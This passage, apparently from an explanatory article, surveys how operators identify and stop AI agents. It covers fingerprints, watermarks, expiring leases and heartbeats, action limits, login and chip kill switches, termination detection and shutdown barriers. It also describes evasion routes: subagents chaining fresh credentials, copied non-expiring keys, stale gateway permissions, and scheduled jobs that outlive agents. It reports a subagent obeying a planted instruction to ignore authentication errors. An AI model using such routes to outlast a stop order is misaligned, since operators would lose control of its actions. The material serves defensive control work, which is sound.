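Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, designed a fingerprint, TrFP, that survives such rearrangement. They give a model 200 test inputs and measure how strongly each of its layers changes the model's internal representation of the input. They compared TrFP with five older methods on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, and counted a similarity score of 0.5 or more as a match:

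| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TrFP | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal representations | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal representations | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Internal attention patterns | 100% | 71.4% |

PCS could not compare seven compressed models, so its figures cover fewer pairs. The cut-off of 0.5 also puts the last three methods at a disadvantage. REEF gave related pairs an average score of 0.89 and unrelated pairs 0.73, so a higher cut-off would have avoided many false matches. Some errors would have remained, because Tang and colleagues found that some unrelated models scored higher than related ones. TrFP also still worked well after further training, but it needs access to the suspect model's internal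 calculations, so responders who can only send questions to a model on somebody else's server cannot use it.

A watermark may help if only text is available. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) alter the last layer of a model so that it slightly favours certain words. The developer publishes the altered weights and keeps the original ones private. To test a text, the developer calculates how much more likely it is under the altered model than under the original. This test detected at least 99 per cent of watermarked texts with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The watermark cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

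Further training badly weakens the mark. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, put OpenStamp's watermark into two older models and tested passages of 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words:

| Change to the watermarked model | Detected, Llama-2-7B | Detected, Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 94.8% | 85.4% |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 94.8% | 86.0% |
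| Removing 30 per cent of the weights | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| 500 steps of further training | 28.8% | 11.6% |

The further training used only about two million tokens of ordinary web text and was not designed to remove the watermark. There were no false positives in 500 unmarked texts for each model. Shekhar and colleagues also found that most marked texts still scored higher than unmarked ones after the training, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but also cause some false alarms.

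Developers can instead train a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary further training erased one older mark of this kind, while its own mark survived better. Deliberate removal is a more serious threat. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) describes attacks that defeated most of the fingerprints it tested while leaving the models almost as useful. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which recognises a model by its internal activity when it refuses a request. The method was highly accurate in a test on 76 modified versions, but it is vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training, which somebody preparing a model for an attack might well make.

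All these methods need a suspect file, model or text to test, so they cannot show where other copies are. A match also identifies the model rather than the agent or its owner. If the weights are public, anyone who downloaded them could have started the agent. If they are private, a match is evidence of a leak or theft, and the developer can start by investigating the people and agents that had access to the weights.

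## Permissions that expire, and proof that nothing is left running

If an agent's permission expires unless somebody renews it, an operator can stop the agent without finding it or even knowing that it exists. The agent loses its permission if it hears nothing, whereas a soldier who hears nothing may fight on, as Hiroo Onoda did for nearly thirty years.

### Leases and heartbeats

A lease is a permission that expires unless it is renewed. Suppose an agent has a five-minute lease on a company's payment system. To stop the agent's payments, the operator instructs the service that renews leases to stop renewing this one, and within about five minutes the payment system stops accepting the agent's requests. The order doesn't have to reach the agent, its program or its machine.

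If the renewal service refuses only agents on a stop list, any agent missing from that list keeps getting renewals. Renewing only agents on an approved list avoids this, because an agent missing from the list loses its access. If a useful agent is left off by mistake, the error comes to light quickly because its owner will complain when it stops working.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, applies the idea to subagents. A parent agent sends out a regular heartbeat, and its subagents can't use any service without a recent one:

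1. The parent creates the subagent's keys and a credential that ties the subagent to that parent.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message containing the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to its subagents.
3. When a subagent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number. The subagent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and the tie to the parent, and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old.

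To check a heartbeat, the service needs only a clock and the parent's public key, which it saved earlier. Heartbeats therefore still expire when the network between the service and the operator is down. With an ordinary lease, the service would have to ask a central server whether the lease was still valid.

Let $W_{\max}$ be the greatest age at which a service accepts a heartbeat, $\Delta h$ the interval between heartbeats, and $\epsilon$ the largest difference between the clocks. After its parent stops, a subagent can keep getting access for at most

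$$W = W_{\max} + \Delta h + \epsilon.$$

With a clock difference of one second, the settings above give 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

Deochake tested this with five GPT-4o-mini agents, which kept making tool calls after Deochake killed the agent above them. With ordinary access tokens that last an hour, they made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds, a rate that would have allowed about 14,000 before the tokens expired. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. The 90-fold improvement that Deochake reports comes from comparing the method's 40-second limit with hour-long tokens. The improvement is 7.5-fold over the five-minute certificates that some systems already use.

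An agent doesn't have to cooperate for this to work. In another test, a planted instruction told a subagent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The subagent tried to, and all ten of its attempts failed.

Heartbeats also shorten the roster an operator needs. In the earlier example of 85 agents, stopping the top one would cut off the other 84, including the five that nobody had listed. When Deochake killed the top agent in a tree of 49, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds. But an unlisted agent at the top of its own tree would keep sending heartbeats to its subagents. Subagents also lose access when their parent finishes normally, so the method doesn't suit background work that should outlive its parent, unless another agent takes over the heartbeats.

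### How much an agent can still do

Suppose an agent acts 20 times a second and its credential lasts 300 seconds. The operator gives a stop order, and the renewal service learns of it five seconds later. In the worst case, the agent renews its credential just before those five seconds are up and can then act for another 300. In general, an agent that acts $v$ times a second, with a credential lifetime of $T$ seconds and a delay of $d$ seconds, can act at most

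$$N = v(T + d)$$

more times. In this example, that is 20 × 305 = 6,100 actions. With a 30-second lifetime it is 700. Cutting the delay from five seconds to one would prevent only 80 actions in either case, so a shorter lifetime helps far more than a faster order.

These are upper limits. If agents renew only when their credentials expire, the average agent has half the lifetime left when the service starts refusing renewals. With 300-second credentials, it would act about 3,100 more times.

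The limit also applies to each agent separately, so 85 agents with 300-second credentials could act 518,500 times between them. It fails completely if agents can give their subagents a fresh lifetime. Suppose an agent's credential expires at 12:05. At 12:04 the agent starts a subagent with a new five-minute credential, which expires at 12:09, and at 12:08 the subagent does the same. The chain can continue indefinitely without anyone renewing a credential. To prevent this, a subagent's credential must expire no later than its parent's unless the operator's own service extends it.

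Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, proposes limiting the number of actions instead of the time. A credential might be good for 50 actions, after which the agent has to ask for another. Parakhin compared this with other methods in a simulation of one agent that acted 100 times in each step of simulated time:

| How the agent loses its permission | Actions after the revocation |
|---|---:|
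| The credential expires after 60 steps | 6,000 |
| The agent checks its permission every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| A revocation message arrives after 5 steps | 500 |
| The credential runs out after 50 actions | 50 |

These results follow from the settings, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test how real systems behave. In a second scenario, with slower agents that acted at random, the averages for the four methods were much closer, between 15 and 35 actions.

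A limit on actions suits fast agents because it holds however quickly they work. It requires one renewal for every 50 actions. But an agent that acts once a day could keep going for 50 days, so a credential should probably have a time limit as well. Parakhin also points out that a hostile agent could spend its remaining actions on whatever does the most damage.

### What escapes an expiring permission

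An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own machine can go on deleting local files or writing software there after every credential has expired, because this work doesn't need permission from a remote service. An agent that read 50 customer records before losing access also still has them, as Parakhin notes, and could pass them on by any route that remains open.

An agent can also escape the time limit by copying a key with no expiry date, which it can use until somebody revokes it. This makes $T$ in the formula unlimited. Such keys are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the usual agent credential as a broad, exportable secret that works for whoever has it. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in the settings that a program reads when it starts.

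Heartbeats limit how long some stolen keys work. When Deochake stole a subagent's key and its latest heartbeat, the thief and the real subagent both lost access about 13 seconds after the operator revoked the parent. But a thief who takes the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every service to reject that key, which again requires a working network. Deochake therefore recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that doesn't release it, and *Agent Authenticator* proposes the same for agents' login keys. A copy of the agent on another machine could not take such a key with it.

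Expiry also has no effect at a service that doesn't check. A service that does check may use an old copy of the permission. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) reproduced this fault on 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways, which decide whether an agent's request reaches a tool, and each had saved a copy of the agent's permission. Two relays were each supposed to pass a revocation on to four gateways. The researchers cut the link between one relay and its gateways.

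That relay still acknowledged the revocation and stored it, so the revocation appeared complete to the sender. But 112 of the agent's 225 later requests went through and changed files or database records. The number was the same in all 30 rounds because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to the four gateways that missed the message, so it doesn't indicate how often real revocations fail. After the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every request.

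Liu and colleagues also tried this with an agent that chose its own next step after each result. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later requests. When part of the path was cut, the agent made 344 more requests, and 145 of them changed something. If the gateways' saved copies had carried an expiry time, this access would have ended without any message getting through.

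### When renewals fail by mistake

A system that stops agents when renewals stop will also stop them when the renewal service breaks down. Suppose that agents renew their credentials halfway through each lifetime and the service then fails for ten minutes. With 20 actions a second and a five-second delay, as before, the choice looks like this:

| Credential lifetime | Most actions after a stop order | Effect of a ten-minute failure |
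|---|---:|---|
| 30 seconds | 700 | Every agent loses access within 30 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 6,100 | Every agent loses access within 5 minutes |
| 1 hour | 72,100 | No agent loses access |

Losing an occasional renewal message, or heartbeat, is a smaller problem. Deochake simulated 100 subagents over 100 heartbeats and found that services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests when one heartbeat in ten went missing, and 1.24 per cent when three in ten did. But the simulation assumed that messages fail independently, whereas a broken network loses them all at once. With Deochake's recommended settings, 40 seconds without heartbeats freezes every legitimate agent in the group, and Deochake acknowledges that this would be unacceptable for critical work.

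Most ways to soften this also give a rogue agent more time. A parent can sign heartbeats in advance to get its subagents through a planned interruption, but a stop order then can't take effect until those heartbeats run out. A grace period of two extra heartbeats would raise the limit from 40 seconds to 60. Sending each heartbeat by two separate routes is better because it doesn't raise the limit. In the simulation, it cut wrongful refusals from 0.15 to 0.01 per cent.

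Slow clocks are easier to overlook. If a service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, old heartbeats look recent and the limit grows from 40 seconds to 70. If the clock runs 30 seconds ahead, agents lose access too early, which is safer but will annoy their owners.

Expiry can also interrupt an agent partway through a task, for instance after it has taken money out of one account but before it has paid the money into another. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that Bhakti Pitre of the software company ServiceNow argues for matching the response to the risk. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause, but if somebody tricks an agent into giving discounts of 100 per cent when its limit is 10, Pitre would "pull the plug". A credential expires the same way in either case, so short lifetimes suit actions such as payments better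 than reading a manual.

### Stopping agents through their logins

Many companies already use login software that could cut off an agent everywhere at once. Okta, which sells such software, describes its "kill switch" for agents on a support page. In the version of that page from June 2026, it consists of three manual steps:

1. Disable the agent's record.
2. Disable the application linked to it.
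3. Disable the authorization server that issues its tokens.

After this, the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has keep working until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them separately. If they last an hour, an agent that acts 20 times a second could act up to 72,000 more times after the administrator finishes all three steps. Disabling the authorization server could also cut off any other agents that rely on it.

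The switch had no automatic triggers. They were planned, but no release included them, so companies that wanted a fast response had to set up their own alerts and keep written instructions for staff.

Okta's advertising goes further and describes a feature that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. The two descriptions may apply to different features or releases. An administrator would do well to find out before an emergency whether a token an agent already holds really stops working.

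In July 2026, Okta also began taking requests for an early research version of a gateway for agents. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the gateway monitors agents' actions and allows or blocks them in real time. Like Khan's SoundGate, it could block an agent's next action without waiting for a token to expire, but it could not block actions that bypass it.

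### Stopping agents through the chips they run on

An agent can't produce anything new if its model has no chips to run on. In 2024, James Petrie proposed AI chips that would stop working unless they had an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Each chip would check the licence itself, without an internet connection. Petrie thought manufacturers could add a simple version to some existing chips by updating their built-in software, though someone with physical access to the chips might be able to defeat it.

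Petrie's paper describes a design, not a product. The design was meant mainly to enforce export controls and prevent unregulated training of powerful models, not to stop particular agents. The industry has also resisted the idea. In August 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publicly rejected putting kill switches in its chips.

A chip licence works like a lease. If chips had to renew their licences every week, a model could keep running for up to a week after the regulator stopped granting renewals. The owner of a data centre can switch off its machines much sooner, so licences would matter mostly when the owner refuses to help or nobody knows who has the chips.

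Refusing a licence would also stop every agent that shares the model, including the harmless ones. But it would not stop work that needs no AI chip. A payment that an agent scheduled yesterday will go out tonight whether or not any model is running.

### Counting messages to find out when work has ended

Expiry limits what agents can do after a stop order, but an operator may also need to know when the agents' work has ended, for example before restoring a damaged database. Asking each agent in turn is unreliable because an agent that reports being idle may receive new work while the operator asks the next one.

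Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem of detecting when nothing is left running among programs that pass work to one another. Shankar (2018), in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations*, specifies that one participant is active at the start and the others become active only when they receive a message. The method requires a receipt for every message, and the timing of the receipts indicates when all the work has finished.

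An agent that receives its first message holds back the receipt. It sends that receipt only when it has finished its work and has receipts for every message it sent. Until then, it returns the receipt for any other message immediately. After sending the held receipt, it treats the next message it receives as a first message. The agent that started the work never holds back a receipt.

Suppose agent A starts the work and agents B and C help. The last three columns give the number of receipts each agent is still waiting for after the step:

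| Step | What happens | A | B | C |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | A gives B a task; B holds back the receipt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B gives C part of the task; C holds back the receipt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | B finishes its own part but has no receipt from C, so it still can't send A's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | C sends B a correction; B returns that receipt at once and starts working again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | C finishes and sends B the receipt it held back | 1 | 0 | 0 |
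| 6 | B finishes and sends A the receipt it held back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once A has finished its own work too, it can report that everything has ended. Someone who asked B after step 3 and C after step 5 would have got an idle report from each, although B was working again by then.

The method is correct because an agent that is still working always keeps another one waiting. If C is active, it hasn't yet sent B its receipt, so B can't send its own receipt to A, and A is still waiting. The same argument works for a chain of any length, so if A has finished and isn't waiting for any receipts, no other agent can be active.

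This requires a receipt for every message, and all work must be passed along routes that use receipts. If B had left C a note on a shared message board, as the OpenAI agents did for one another, no agent would have been waiting for a receipt, and A could have reported that everything had ended while C was still working. A lost receipt causes the opposite error, which is safer for a stop order. If C crashes before sending its receipt, B and A wait forever, and A never reports completion.

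The method also only observes. It doesn't stop any work, and an agent that sends its receipts too early can defeat it.

### Work that can act without a running process

Timers break one of the conditions, because a timer can start new work when no agent has sent a message. An agent might schedule a payment for midnight and exit at six in the evening. At seven, every process has ended and every receipt has arrived, but the payment will still go out.

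Zhu and Wang designed their shutdown procedure, published in September 2026, for leftovers of this kind. The question it answers is narrower than whether everything is idle. It asks whether anything can still take effect under one particular grant of authority, which they call a root. Each kind of leftover needs a barrier at the place where it would take effect:

| What is left behind | How it can act later | What the barrier does |
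|---|---|---|
| A message in a queue | A worker on another machine collects it and does the task | Rejects tasks under the withdrawn authority |
| A timer or scheduled job | It starts a new process at the set time | Disables the job and accounts for any runs it has already started |
| A reservation with an outside provider | Another program confirms it | Refuses the confirmation |
| A credential made from an earlier one | Whoever has it uses it | Refuses the credential, even if the earlier one has already gone |

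Suppose a manager authorises an agent to organise a conference. The agent reserves a hall, schedules a payment to the caterer for midnight and puts an invitation in a queue. The manager then cancels the conference. The procedure works like this:

1. **The cut.** At 18:00:00, a central ledger permanently withdraws the manager's grant. Nobody can create new permissions from it after that. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of tasks on their way from one service to another.
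2. **The search.** The procedure finds everything on those services that depends on the withdrawn grant, which here means the reservation, the payment and the invitation.
3. **The barriers.** Each service installs its own barrier and from then on refuses anything under the grant. The booking service does this at 18:00:03, and the payment service at 18:00:04.
4. **Late arrivals.** At 18:00:02, the booking service accepted a confirmation for the hall. This came after the cut but before the barrier, so the booking stands. The service must issue a signed record of it.
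5. **Tasks in transit.** Every task that was moving between services has its own number. For each one, somebody must show that the receiving service accepted it, that a barrier refused it or that it expired under an enforced deadline.
6. **The verdict.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program combines the reports.

The cut alone is not enough, because the payment service may have accepted the midnight payment hours ago and may not check the grant again before sending it unless the barrier makes it do so. The services don't need to agree on the exact time, because each one uses the order of entries in its own log to decide whether an action came before or after its barrier.

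Numbering the tasks in transit prevents an error that Dijkstra and Scholten's receipts also prevent. Without the numbers, a task could be missed if the queue correctly reported that it was empty just after sending the task, and the worker correctly reported that it had nothing just before the task arrived.

The verdict "not quiescent" takes priority over "indeterminate". If the reports show that something can still act under the grant, missing reports don't change the verdict. In the example, "quiescent" would mean that no new action could follow from the manager's grant, but the manager would still have to cancel the hall.

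Some work may have a second source of authority. If a colleague has separately authorised the invitations, the worker that sends them can continue once the ledger records that the work now runs on the colleague's grant. Liu and colleagues' VERA similarly lets an agent continue if it has another valid parent. If the invitations needed both people's approval, the worker stops sending them.

### Seventeen tests of late actions

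Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and tested it on 17 cases, which all ended as they had expected. The most useful cases compared different ways of stopping the same action. A worker process had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. It then acknowledged the cancellation and submitted the action anyway:

| What the operator had done | Cases | What happened to the late action |
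|---|---:|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
| Cancelled the task and made the cut | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and installed a barrier | 2 | Rejected both times |

The worker behaved the same way each time, so the barrier must have made the difference. Barriers also held in two harder cases, one where the system restarted after installing the barrier and one where a process tried to act on data it had loaded before the cut.

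Eleven of the 17 cases ended in one of the three verdicts: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. One indeterminate case involved a service that gave no information about its work, and the other involved a service without a barrier. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results. It also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered, even though they had recalculated the fingerprints to hide the changes.

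The tests are good evidence that the software follows its own rules but weak evidence about real services, because they used no outside provider and the actions were only entries in a file. Khan's tests of agent frameworks also found actions taking effect after a cancellation, which at least shows that the problem exists in software people use.

### Only the services on the list

The verdict covers only registered services, so the system can report "quiescent" while a job waits to run at a provider missing from the list. This is another form of the incomplete roster problem.

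Barriers at the services agents use may be easier to manage than a list of the agents themselves. A company might have 900 running agents that change every few minutes and 40 services that change a few times a year. A barrier at the payment service also stops unlisted agents if they use the withdrawn authority, but an unlisted agent with a separate credential could still make payments.

Registering an outside service isn't enough if the service doesn't show which jobs are waiting and has no way to block them. Zhu and Wang prove that it is then not always possible to tell from the remaining evidence whether the work has ended, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate". This verdict could be common in practice, because the procedure requires more than ordinary cancel commands provide.

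An expiry time can help if the provider enforces it. For example, if the provider reliably cancels unconfirmed reservations at midnight, the operator can count an unconfirmed reservation as closed after midnight.
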